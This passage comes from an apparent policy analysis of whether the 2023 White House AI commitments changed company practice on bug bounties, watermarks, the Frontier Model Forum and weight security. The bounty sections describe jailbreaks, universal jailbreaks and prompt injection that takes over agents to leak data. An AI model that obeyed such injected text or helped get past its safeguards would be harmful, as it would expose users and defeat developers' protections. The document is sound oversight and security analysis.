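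The two results for Nvidia are compatible because Jones checked whether a company accepted reports of flaws, while Wang and colleagues checked whether it offered a reward for them. Jones was also checking promises to the British government, which had asked companies for clear ways to report flaws in their models. A company that improved its reporting page in late 2023 might have done so for the British government or the White House.

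The scores for this commitment are also a poor guide to what the pledge changed. OpenAI received both points, although its ongoing bounty program began before the pledge and did not pay for reports of unsafe answers. The evidence that the pledge made a difference is strongest for Google, which received only one point.

### Why a bounty could leave out jailbreaks

Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch argued in July 2024 that the commitment was too vague to achieve much. He told Transformer that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies". In his view, Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment with programs that excluded jailbreaks and other ways of getting a model to help with misuse.

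The text supports him, since it mentions "unsafe behaviors" only as an example of the weaknesses that a new bounty, contest or prize might reward. A company could instead add its AI systems to an existing bug bounty, and the text did not require it to change what that bounty paid for. It could comply by listing its chatbot as a product and applying the rules it had always used for websites.

Stein-Perlman was harder on OpenAI, which he thought had failed to meet the commitment because its bounty excluded problems with its models. But the same generous reading seems to apply to OpenAI too, since its bounty covered ChatGPT, and Wang and colleagues gave the company full marks. A reader who thinks "AI systems" must include the model's behaviour, and not just the website around it, would agree with Stein-Perlman.

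Under its October 2023 rules, Google would pay for reports of a hidden prompt injection that changed something in a victim's account, the extraction of sensitive training data, or the theft of a secret model's exact weights. It wouldn't pay users for getting the model to produce false or prohibited content in their own sessions, and it sent those complaints to a separate reporting channel. Rewards under the wider programme ranged from $100 to $31,337, according to TechRepublic's *Google Offers Bug Bounties for Generative AI Security Vulnerabilities*.

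Companies had serious arguments for excluding jailbreaks. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the session of the person who performs it, and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. Meta objected to problems that researchers could not reproduce consistently. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that "all currently deployed models are jailbreakable to some extent". A company that paid for every jailbreak might therefore spend a lot of money on thousands of reports that showed the same thing.

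Companies tended to pay for reports of flaws that could hurt them or their customers directly. In the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, 9 of the 10 that mentioned model extraction, in which an attacker copies a company's model, accepted reports of it. So did 10 of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection, but only 3 of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks. Difficulty of repair doesn't fully explain this difference, because developers have no complete fix for prompt injection either. Companies would have had reason to pay for reports of flaws that could hurt them even without a pledge, but a pledge could have led them to reward reports of unsafe behaviour too.

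*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that companies implicitly threatened to ban people who demonstrated safety flaws, while security researchers had bounties and some protection. A bounty is a weaker incentive if researchers risk losing their accounts by looking for flaws.

### Who now pays for unsafe behaviour

Anthropic was the first of these companies to advertise large rewards for jailbreaks. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, which Anthropic published on 8 August 2024, describes an invite-only programme that already rewarded reports of safety problems in its released models. Axios slightly overstated the case when it reported the same day that no technology company had a formal process for paying people who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

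Anthropic's new scheme offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased safety system, meaning one method that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of topics. To qualify, the method had to make the model answer a set number of specific harmful questions. OpenAI's 2023 objection was partly to bad bounty design, since this design avoids much of the problem with paying for jailbreaks. A one-off bad answer earns nothing, and a successful report gives the company something to fix before release.

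In its announcement, Anthropic wrote only that the scheme "aligns with" the White House commitments and the G7 code of conduct. This wording is weaker than Google's statement, and the scheme came more than a year after the signing.

Anthropic gave a different reason when it raised the top reward to $25,000 in May 2025. It was testing filters meant to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the company had developed the filters to meet its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on which protections more capable models need. Later that month, it moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4 and began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found circulating online.

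OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems on 25 March 2026, two years and eight months after the signing. The program offers rewards for showing, for instance, that an attacker's text can take over someone's AI agent and make it leak private information or do something harmful (OpenAI, 2026). The attack has to work at least half the time. OpenAI explained that misuse of AI was changing along with the technology, and that some of the resulting risks did not count as security vulnerabilities.

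Jailbreaks remain outside OpenAI's public programme, but the company occasionally runs private bounties for particular dangers, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It may also reward other flaws if they lead directly to harm and OpenAI can take "discrete remediation steps" to fix them. It applied a similar test in 2023, when it rejected model safety issues because they were not discrete bugs. Since then, its products have become able to act on a user's behalf, so more unsafe behaviour has an identifiable victim and looks like an ordinary security flaw.

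Other large signatories have moved less. In April 2026 Meta still limited its language-model bounty to privacy and security issues. Google was still rejecting jailbreak reports when Piao and colleagues reviewed its rules in 2025.

Neither Anthropic in 2025 nor OpenAI in 2026 mentioned the White House commitments when it announced its new bug bounty. Nobody had withdrawn the commitments, but President Biden had left office and the government had rescinded his executive order on AI, so companies had less to gain from citing a promise to his administration. However, of the nine companies that Piao and colleagues considered most supportive of AI flaw reports, three mentioned following frameworks such as the White House commitments or the G7 code.

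## Watermarks and provenance labels

Amazon's watermark for AI-made images, like Google's bug bounty, is one of the few actions that a company publicly traced to the commitments. It is still hard to tell whether the fifth commitment, on marking AI-made images and sound, changed what companies did, because several had promised such marks before anyone signed, and a White House adviser had asked for them even earlier.

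### Two ways to mark a file

The commitment let companies choose between watermarks and provenance data, which fail in different ways. Google's watermark, SynthID, changes an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice. *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (Gowal and Kohli, 2023) describes two neural networks trained together, one to add the mark and one to find it. Software can still detect the mark after someone adds a filter, changes the colours or compresses the file, though extreme editing can prevent detection.

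Provenance data accompanies the content, and the main standard for it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The program that makes an image also records the image's origin and signs the record cryptographically, so other software can check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. *Together*, an essay on the website of Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, compares this to a wax seal on an envelope. Anyone can remove the record, and ordinary editing may delete it.

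An unmarked image may be an AI image that lost its mark or came from a program that never adds one. News coverage often confused provenance labels with watermarks. MSPoweruser's *With content credentials feature on Bing, Microsoft will slap identifiers* (2023) called Microsoft's signed records an "invisible digital watermark", which makes them sound harder to remove than they are.

Under the White House text, signatories had to develop "robust" marks and "tools or APIs" for checking whether their own system had made a particular file. The mark had to identify the service or model but not the user. Content that people could readily tell from reality was exempt, as were the default voices of AI assistants. The commitment covered only systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed" and set no deadline for developing one. A company could therefore release an image generator without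 marks and not break the commitment if its marking system wasn't ready.

Ee and O'Brien noted that the commitment left out text, even though the announcement described a broader goal of helping users know when content is AI-generated. They also noted that disinformation campaigns using AI-written text would remain a concern. Text is technically hard to watermark, but they could not tell whether it was left out for that reason or because of some political obstacle.

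### Marks before the signing

Work on provenance data began years before the commitments. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021, according to the group's press release (C2PA, 2021). C2PA combined two older projects, one led by Adobe and the other by Microsoft and the BBC, and released a draft standard that September. Adobe and Microsoft therefore had a working method and a public stake in its success before they signed the commitments.

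Google announced its plans on 10 May 2023, ten weeks before the signing. IPTC (2023), a standards body for the news media, reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was building its models "to include watermarking and other techniques from the start" and would attach metadata to every AI-generated image. The same day, Manyika (2023) wrote in *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start* that Google would "soon" add these techniques to its latest models. Google also had a detector for sound made by one of its own models, AudioLM, which is close to what the second half of the commitment later called for. Google described the detector as nearly 99% accurate.

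Microsoft followed on 23 May, promising to use the C2PA standard to sign images from Bing Image Creator and its Designer program "in the coming months". IPTC (2023) observed that this went further than Google's plan because users could verify who had added the information and when.

The image generator Midjourney and the picture agency Shutterstock announced similar labelling the day after Google. Neither ever signed the White House commitments, so their announcements help show what the industry would have done without the commitments. At least some companies were ready to promise labels without pledging anything to the government.

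### The White House request in April

The May announcements followed an April request about watermarking from White House adviser Anne Neuberger, so they do not clearly show what the companies would have done without government involvement. Neuberger met the executives on the sidelines of a security conference in San Francisco. An official recalled the request as "would you be in a position to consider watermarking content you generate", according to FedScoop's *White House cyber adviser raises AI watermarking in private meeting*. Pichai and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended a meeting with Vice President Harris on 4 May, according to the White House (2023) list of participants. Google made its announcement six days after that meeting, and Microsoft nineteen days after it.

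The case for White House influence is weakest for Microsoft. It had already spent more than two years on the standard it promised to use, so a question in April can't have started that work. At most, the conversation may have affected when Microsoft added the standard to its image products, or how much attention Nadella gave it on stage.

Google is harder to judge. FedScoop named OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies at the April meeting but did not mention Google. It listed three main subjects for the May meeting, none of them specifically about watermarking: openness with policymakers and the public, ways of evaluating AI systems, and security against attackers. Google's plan also relied on a metadata vocabulary from an outside standards body, which would have been difficult to arrange in six days. Yet Pichai had just met with the Vice President to discuss responsible AI, and a company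 preparing for such a meeting might well promise to mark every image instead of some.

It is hard to separate pressure from co-operation in this meeting. Industry leaders had invited Neuberger, and FedScoop reported some consensus among technologists in government and business that watermarking was a good idea. She may have been encouraging companies to do something they already favoured.

OpenAI heard the same request as Microsoft in April and signed the same commitment in July, but it did not start attaching C2PA data to images from its DALL-E 3 model until February 2024. The most obvious difference is that Microsoft had helped to create the standard. This suggests that what a company had already built affected how soon it marked its images more than the government's request did.

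### What companies launched after July

| Date | Company | Launch | Kind of mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Google | SynthID for images from its Imagen model, for a limited number of customers | Watermark |
| September 2023 | Microsoft | Content Credentials, labels based on the C2PA standard, for images made in Bing | Provenance data |
| November 2023 | Amazon | Marks on all images from Titan Image Generator | Watermark |
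| February 2024 | OpenAI | C2PA data on images from DALL-E 3 | Provenance data |
| February 2024 | Meta | Plan to label AI images from other companies' tools on its social networks | Visible label |
| April 2024 | Amazon | Tool that checks whether Titan made an image | Detector |

Google launched SynthID 39 days after signing the commitments. Axios' *Google debuts a new way to watermark AI-generated images* (2023) noted that Google had pledged in July to adopt watermarking, but Gowal and Kohli did not mention the pledge when they announced SynthID. Google had already promised watermarks in May, and it is unlikely to have designed, trained and tested SynthID in under six weeks. Signing may have led Google to launch earlier, perhaps while the product was still suitable only for a small group of customers. Microsoft also launched what it had promised in May.

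Amazon's watermark is the most likely example of the commitments changing what a company did. When Amazon introduced Titan Image Generator on 29 November, its vice president for data and AI, Swami Sivasubramanian, said that the images carried an invisible watermark by default "to build on our commitments we made at the White House", according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS rolls out new Titan AI models for image and text generation* (2023). ETCentric's *Amazon Previews Titan Image Generator for Bedrock Clients* summarised an interview in which another Amazon executive, Vasi Philomin, also connected the watermark to the July commitments.

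Amazon delivered the other half of its promise on 23 April 2024, when its cloud division, AWS, made its watermark detector generally available. *Amazon Titan Image Generator and watermark detection API are now available* (AWS, 2024) shows the detector recognising a Titan picture of an iguana and finding no Titan watermark in a meerkat picture from a rival's model. The White House had asked for "tools or APIs", and AWS also offered a preview API that let other software call the detector directly.

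Amazon had reasons besides the July commitments to add the watermark. Google and Microsoft were already marking images, so a new generator that didn't would have compared badly with theirs. President Biden's executive order, issued a month before the Titan launch, had also directed the Commerce Department to develop guidance on watermarking (Fortune, 2023). But Amazon's executives cited the commitments, not the order, and the product matched both parts of the pledge. The commitments probably influenced at least the decisions to make the watermark a default and to release a detector, even if competition would have led Amazon to add some kind of label anyway.

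OpenAI's record is less favourable. DALL-E 3, which the July commitments very probably covered, reached ChatGPT users in October 2023. For about four months, OpenAI's service produced images without C2PA data, while Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which used the same model, attached it. OpenAI could have relied on the clause that limited the watermarking commitment to systems introduced after a watermark was ready. It later built a detector for DALL-E 3 images and joined C2PA.

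Meta put visible marks on photorealistic images from its own AI tools and developed AudioSeal, a watermark for AI-generated speech. Its February 2024 plan to look for marks on other people's posts went further than the commitment, which asked companies only to mark what their own systems made. Upcoming elections in many countries were a more immediate reason for that plan and for OpenAI's decision the same month. That February, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among 27 companies that signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI election content, according to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The timing of the plan and the decision fits the accord better than a promise from the previous summer.

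### How eight companies passed without marking anything

The signatories averaged 92.2% on this commitment in the study by Wang and colleagues, the highest average for any of the eight commitments. Eight companies passed automatically because they had no flagship product that made images or sound: Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such companies satisfied the criteria "vacuously".

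The average for the other eight was 83.9%. Their individual scores give a slightly different figure:

| Company | Points out of 4 | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 4 each | – |
| Stability AI | 3 | A mark for audio |
| Apple | 0 | Everything |

These add up to 27 points out of 32, or 84.4%. One of Amazon's points was also automatic, since its Nova models produced no audio. Leaving that point out gives 26 of 31, or 83.9%, which may explain the published number.

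Apple accounts for most of the shortfall, as the other seven companies earned 27 of 28 points. Apple had said it intended to label AI-generated images in their metadata, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had done so by the end of 2024, five months after it signed.

That score is high even without the automatic passes, but companies earned some of the points for work they did before the pledge. One of the four criteria is whether a company works with others on a technical standard. Microsoft earned that point for co-founding C2PA, and Adobe earned it for forming its own industry initiative, which is older than C2PA. Six of the eight companies sat on C2PA's steering committee.

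The scoring was also generous about detection, since a yes-or-no score can't distinguish a plan from a working product. Meta received the point for a detection tool because it "mentions building" tools that could identify markers at scale. Amazon received the same point for a detector that customers could already use for Titan images and an update it was still rolling out for Nova.

### What the marks achieve

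A watermark or label helps only if it stays with the file and someone checks for it. Android Authority complained that people had to visit a third-party site to check Google's AI metadata, which most would not do. It asked Google whether Photos or Chrome would show the information directly and received no answer. Sims has since reported, in *Google is making AI images easier to create*, that Google is adding checks for both SynthID and C2PA data to Search and Chrome.

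Tests in 2025 found large gaps in watermarking by image generators and in labeling by platforms. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in only a minority. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave users any indication that the video was artificial. The company that made the video had roughly met the fifth commitment, but most viewers would still not have learned from the C2PA data that the video was AI-generated.

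Marks are also weakest against people who intend to deceive. Axios predicted in August 2023 that such people would choose generators that add no labels. Stability AI added provenance data to images made through its online service, but it also publishes model weights, which people can download and run on their own computers without using that service. The hope was that if most large companies labelled their images, people would learn to be suspicious of unlabelled ones. That would require labels to be common and easy to see, and in 2025 they were neither.

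### From promise to legal duty

Two laws now cover much of what the companies promised on watermarks and provenance labels. One is the European Union's AI Act. Article 50 requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. People and organisations that publish deepfakes must also disclose them, with some exceptions. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026, though the European Commission later proposed more time for generators already on the market. For large companies, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

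California's AI Transparency Act, also passed in 2024, is closer to the White House text. It covers images, video and audio but not writing, and applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the company and the system, offer users a visible label, and supply a free detection tool. Legislators later moved the start date from January to August 2026. They also required large online platforms, starting in 2027, to show users the provenance data in uploaded files, which addresses the failure The Washington Post found.

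Both laws set a deadline for starting, which the commitment did not. They also make later evidence less useful for judging the commitment, since a company that adds marks in 2026 may only be obeying the law. The signatories meant the commitments to last only until comparable regulation arrived, and that regulation is nearly in place for image and audio marks.

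## Information sharing and the Frontier Model Forum

A company needs partners to keep the second commitment, which covers sharing information about risks and joining or founding a forum, though it can red-team its models, pay for reports of flaws and label AI-generated images without them.

On 26 July 2023, five days after the signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a new industry body for the safety of the most advanced AI models. It closely matched what the companies had just promised. On timing alone, it is probably the best candidate for a change that the commitments caused.

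### The link to the pledge

When the four founding companies launched the Forum, they did not mention the commitments they had made the previous Friday. Their joint announcement, published on Google's blog as *Frontier Model Forum*, includes a statement from a senior executive at each company, and none of these statements refers to the White House. The companies did credit the American and British governments, the European Union, the OECD and the G7 with important work on AI risks.

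The wording still connects the Forum to the White House commitments, as two of the Forum's objectives share phrases with the eighth commitment. One was to support work on problems such as "early cancer detection and prevention, and combating cyber threats", and the other was to help the public understand "the nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact of the technology". The founders also defined frontier models much as the July text had, as models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Members had to have already deployed such a model, so no company would have been eligible under a literal reading.

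Whoever wrote one text had probably seen the other, but this doesn't tell us whether the pledge caused the Forum. Five days is very little time for four rivals to agree on objectives, membership rules and a joint statement, so they had probably started before the signing. They may have started because White House officials were asking for such a body. Or the companies may have already wanted one, and the White House may have written their plan into the commitment, which would have produced the same two texts.

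However, the companies didn't need to have much ready to announce the Forum. They had yet to settle its charter, governance and funding, and they did not name an executive director until October. They could have put the announcement together in a few weeks to show that they were keeping their word.

The companies also had a reason to organise unrelated to the pledge, since companies that expect regulation often form trade bodies. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described the Forum as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, has since told Congress that it has a policy against lobbying.

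### Older forums and the antitrust problem

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had already founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and the Forum's founders named it as a body they might work with. The pledge let companies join an existing forum, so some could have cited the Partnership and done nothing more. But the Partnership also includes charities, universities and news organisations, and companies are unlikely to discuss unfixed weaknesses in their models in such a large and mixed group. The Forum admits only companies that can build or deploy frontier models, which makes confidential exchanges easier.

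Antitrust law limits what rival developers may agree to, because competitors can use agreements to fix prices or hold back products. For example, one developer might warn the others that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they might all delay similar models. The delay might make the public safer, but a regulator or customer could call it an illegal agreement to restrict supply.

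Ee and O'Brien suggested in 2023 that the White House's endorsement of information sharing might ease this worry. A company accused of collusion could at least point out that the government had asked it to share safety information, and officials might be reluctant to prosecute it for sharing it. But the endorsement doesn't change the law, bind a later administration or prevent private lawsuits.

The companies evidently still saw a legal risk. The Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what they could share and what legal protections they needed. As late as June 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) called for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. The government's backing may have helped companies start talking, but it did not settle what they could safely share.

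### The Forum's first three years

The Frontier Model Forum issued only two briefs in its first year, according to the dates in its *Publications*, one on the meaning of red-teaming and one on measuring the computing power used in training.

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, ten months after its launch. To join, they had to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of including safety measures in development. Neither company mentioned the White House commitments in its statement on joining. The Forum now had six members, which were the first seven signatories except Inflection. It still had the same six members in June 2026, so none of the nine later signatories had joined.

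The Forum's founders also paid for research by outsiders. With several philanthropic donors, they set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes the fund as a $12 million initiative. It awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. By then the Forum was running the fund itself, because the institute that had managed it was closing down.

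One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that test whether a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Safety teams and regulators can use the test, so the fund produced something useful to companies outside the Forum. But the sums were small for companies of this size. The Forum's own operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025.

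Between April 2025 and February 2026, the Forum published five technical reports on the frameworks for dangerous capabilities that companies had promised at the Seoul summit. Wang and colleagues noted that the reports were partly meant to help companies keep voluntary commitments, but these were the Seoul commitments, not the White House ones. The reports are therefore weak evidence that the White House pledge had any effect, except through the Forum's existence.

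### The agreement to share information

The Forum's members did not have a formal agreement to share information until March 2025, 20 months after they had founded a body for that purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that all members had signed and that sharing was voluntary and restricted to them. It covers three kinds of information:

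- **Flaws in models**, such as jailbreaks, and ways to corrupt training data.
- **Threats**, such as signs that a particular group is trying to break into a developer's systems.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with weapons or hacking, or to act autonomously.

The agreement also allows members to use shared information only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or strengthen their safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A company that hears about a rival's new jailbreak can check its own models for the same weakness, but it isn't supposed to use the report to build a better product. This restriction makes sharing less commercially risky and probably helps with antitrust law too.

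The full agreement isn't public. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, pointed out that outsiders therefore can't tell whether or how the companies will enforce it. Since sharing is voluntary, a member could presumably sign and then share very little.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum did not say how many reports members had exchanged, which companies had contributed or what they had fixed as a result. In May it added that the first year had brought "concrete safety and security improvements", again without examples. Confidentiality explains some of these omissions, but the Forum could publish the number of reports without revealing any member's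 weaknesses.

The best-known example of sharing concerns a threat to the companies' own business. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they were using the Forum to share methods for detecting adversarial distillation, according to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, which cited Bloomberg. In adversarial distillation, someone trains a model on a stronger model's answers without permission from the stronger model's developer. Meserole argued in his testimony that this is also a safety problem, because the copy gains the original's abilities but not its safeguards. His argument is reasonable, but the companies would have wanted to stop rivals from copying their models even if they had never promised to share safety information.

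When the Forum announced the agreement, it cited the mandate its founders had given it in July 2023 and did not mention the White House commitments. President Biden had left office by then, which weakens the case that the commitments had a direct effect. An indirect effect is still possible, because the commitments may have helped create the Forum, whose staff kept working on the agreement after the political pressure had gone.

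### The Forum in 2026

The Forum was more active in 2026 than in its early years. By the end of July it had published six briefs, on subjects such as the security of AI agents and whether developers can monitor a model's written reasoning. Late in the year it released a common scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking, in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works across tasks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Five of the six members, all except Meta, supplied statements of support. The Forum is accepting public comments on the scale until 21 December 2026.

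Two companies can rate the same jailbreak quite differently, so a common scale makes the information they share more useful. The scale also fits the second commitment's aim of common standards, though it came more than three years after the signing, in response to models that are much better at hacking than those of 2023.

Three of the Forum's founders now seem to want a separate body to set standards for frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report by The Information that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. They modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. Its standards would reportedly cover testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight of it, but that plan stalled inside the Trump administration.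 Their interest in a separate authority suggests that they don't see the Forum as the right place to make rules for each other.

### Joining a forum and sharing information

Wang and colleagues divided the second commitment into four indicators, with very different results:

| What a company had to show by the end of 2024 | Companies out of 16 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It had joined or set up a forum | 16 | 100% |
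| It shared information with other companies | 9 | 56.3% |
| It belonged to a forum that shared information on risks | 7 | 43.8% |
| It shared non-public information with government | 2 | 12.5% |

The signatories earned 34 of the 64 available points, or 53.1%. Without the first indicator, the figure falls to 18 of 48, or 37.5%.

All 16 companies met the first indicator because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had set up to work with its new AI Safety Institute. The Frontier Model Forum joined as a founding member in February 2024, about seven months after the first companies signed the commitments. Joining the consortium was therefore new behaviour for the 15 companies that signed in 2023, but the government had created the group and wanted members. Wang and colleagues thought it unclear whether members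 used the consortium to exchange information on risks, so they gave no further points for membership.

Most of the seven companies that met the third indicator did so through the Frontier Model Forum. (Forum members also scored higher overall, as discussed in the section on companies that started behind.) The researchers stopped collecting evidence three months before the Forum's members signed their agreement. Before the agreement, the Forum had mainly arranged briefings on work that its members were publishing. For instance, it helped notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had found. This was useful, but members later agreed to share much more, so a point for this indicator at the end of 2024 is fairly weak evidence of sharing.

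### Testing agreements with the government

Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing with government. Both signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, giving it access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* said that tests under the agreements would build on President Biden's executive order and the voluntary commitments.

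This attribution comes from the government and is weak evidence of why the companies signed. The institute did not exist when the companies made the commitments in July 2023, because the administration established it after the October executive order. OpenAI and Anthropic had also already accepted a similar arrangement in Britain. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that they and Google DeepMind would give the British government early or priority access to their models. The two companies were therefore already willing to let a government examine their models, and the new institute gave them a way to do so in the United States.

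Both agreements survived the change of administration. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which later renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what the models could do.

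These agreements probably involve more sharing with government than anything the signatories did in 2023. They would raise the number of companies that met the fourth indicator from two to at least four. But NIST cited the administration's AI Action Plan as a basis for them and did not mention the 2023 commitments. Elon Musk's xAI never made those commitments, yet its agreement came on the same day as Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's. The government's current demands therefore explain the new agreements better than a promise made three years earlier.

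Meta had made the promise but had no such agreement in June 2026, when the White House publicly pressed it to sign one, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported that the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it. By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

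## Protecting model weights

The third commitment, to protect the weights of unreleased models, is unusually hard to assess. Government testers can examine what a model does, but hardly anyone outside a company sees how it guards the weights. Companies had strong reasons of their own to keep this commitment, yet in the study by Wang and colleagues, signatories scored lower on it than on any other.

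### What the companies agreed to do

The White House text called for companies to give access to model weights only to staff whose jobs required it, and to set up a "robust insider threat detection program" to catch employees or contractors who misused their access. Companies would also store and work with the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

These measures guard against different kinds of theft. A secure environment mainly blocks outsiders. Limiting access reduces the number of people who could copy the weights, or whose stolen password would let someone else copy them. Neither measure stops an engineer who needs the weights for work and decides to sell them, so a company also has to monitor how people use their access.

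The commitments required a company's insider-threat programme to be "consistent with" the protection it gave its most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets. They set no fixed standard for these security measures, so a company that guarded its trade secrets poorly could comply while protecting its weights no better.

The text also described weights as "core intellectual property", which is the main commercial reason to protect them. A competitor who copies the weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were selling access to their models while keeping the weights private, so a leak would have let others offer the same product.

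Theft can also harm people who have no stake in the company. Someone who runs a stolen model on private computers can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't cut off access. A company that considers only its own losses may therefore spend less on security than the public would want. A pledge could have helped close that gap, but this one mostly asked companies to treat weights as they already treated their other valuable secrets.

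The government was worried about theft before any company signed the commitments. Ee and O'Brien noted that Paul Nakasone, head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. White House adviser Anne Neuberger said the government had already briefed leading AI developers on cybersecurity. If those briefings led companies to tighten their security, the improvement came from government pressure rather than the signing.

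### What the companies disclosed

Anthropic published an account of its security practices within days of signing. It was introducing two-party controls, under which no one person can carry out a sensitive action alone. It was also adopting standards for writing software securely and for checking that nobody has tampered with the code it runs. A company could not have planned all this in a few days, so the work very probably began before the signing. The pledge may have affected when Anthropic described the work publicly, though the third commitment did not require a public description.

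Microsoft described its controls in its October 2023 update for the British safety summit. In 2024, OpenAI described the computing systems it uses for research, including AccessManager, a service that controls which staff can reach sensitive resources such as weights. That same year, Google published a general description of how it protects its production services.

Wang and colleagues used one indicator for each of the three measures and looked for evidence specifically about weights. A company got no credit for good general cybersecurity or for restricting access to its data and code.

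| Company | Secure environment | Insider programme | Limited access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 66.7% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 66.7% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33.3% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33.3% |
| The other 11 signatories | No | No | No | 0% |

Only Anthropic disclosed an insider risk programme, which it mentioned in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The researchers' requirement is stricter than the pledge. They found no insider programme "specific to Nova", Amazon's family of models, but a programme covering all of Amazon's trade secrets could have satisfied the pledge.

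The researchers also seem to have applied the rule about weights unevenly. Anthropic did not get the point for limited access because its policy described tools for managing access but did not say that they restricted access to weights. Cohere did not get it either, although the company said that it limited cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to employees who needed them for their role. Google got the point for a similar statement about its production services in general. Taking the point from Google would lower the average for this commitment by about two percentage points, and giving one to Cohere instead would raise it by the same amount, so the overall result would hardly change.

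Microsoft's two points were supposed to be about its flagship model, Phi-4, but the evidence comes from a document published more than a year earlier. That document describes Microsoft's AI security in general, so it can't establish how the company protected Phi-4.

### Two averages in one paper

The published paper by Wang and colleagues gives two different averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the main text. Only the 17% figure fits their other results.

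The main text also reports that 11 companies scored zero and that the three best scored 66.7%, or two points out of three. That leaves two companies, which scored less than the best three and so had at most one point each. The highest possible total is therefore:

(3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 8 points

Sixteen companies could earn up to three points each, or 48 in total. Their scores add up to eight points, which is 16.7%, or 17% when rounded. An average of 22.9% would require 11 points.

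The extra three points probably come from Palantir. In one appendix table, Wang and colleagues give Palantir all three points by default because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. Elsewhere they list it among the companies that scored zero, and its overall score of 36.7%, or 11 of 30 points, also leaves out the three default points. They seem to have changed Palantir's score without updating the average in the text.

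Watermarking had the highest average score of the eight commitments and weight security the lowest, partly because the scoring treated pledges that didn't apply in opposite ways. Eight companies received full marks on watermarking by default because the pledge didn't apply to them, while Palantir ended up with zero on weight security although that pledge hardly applied to it.

### What a zero can mean

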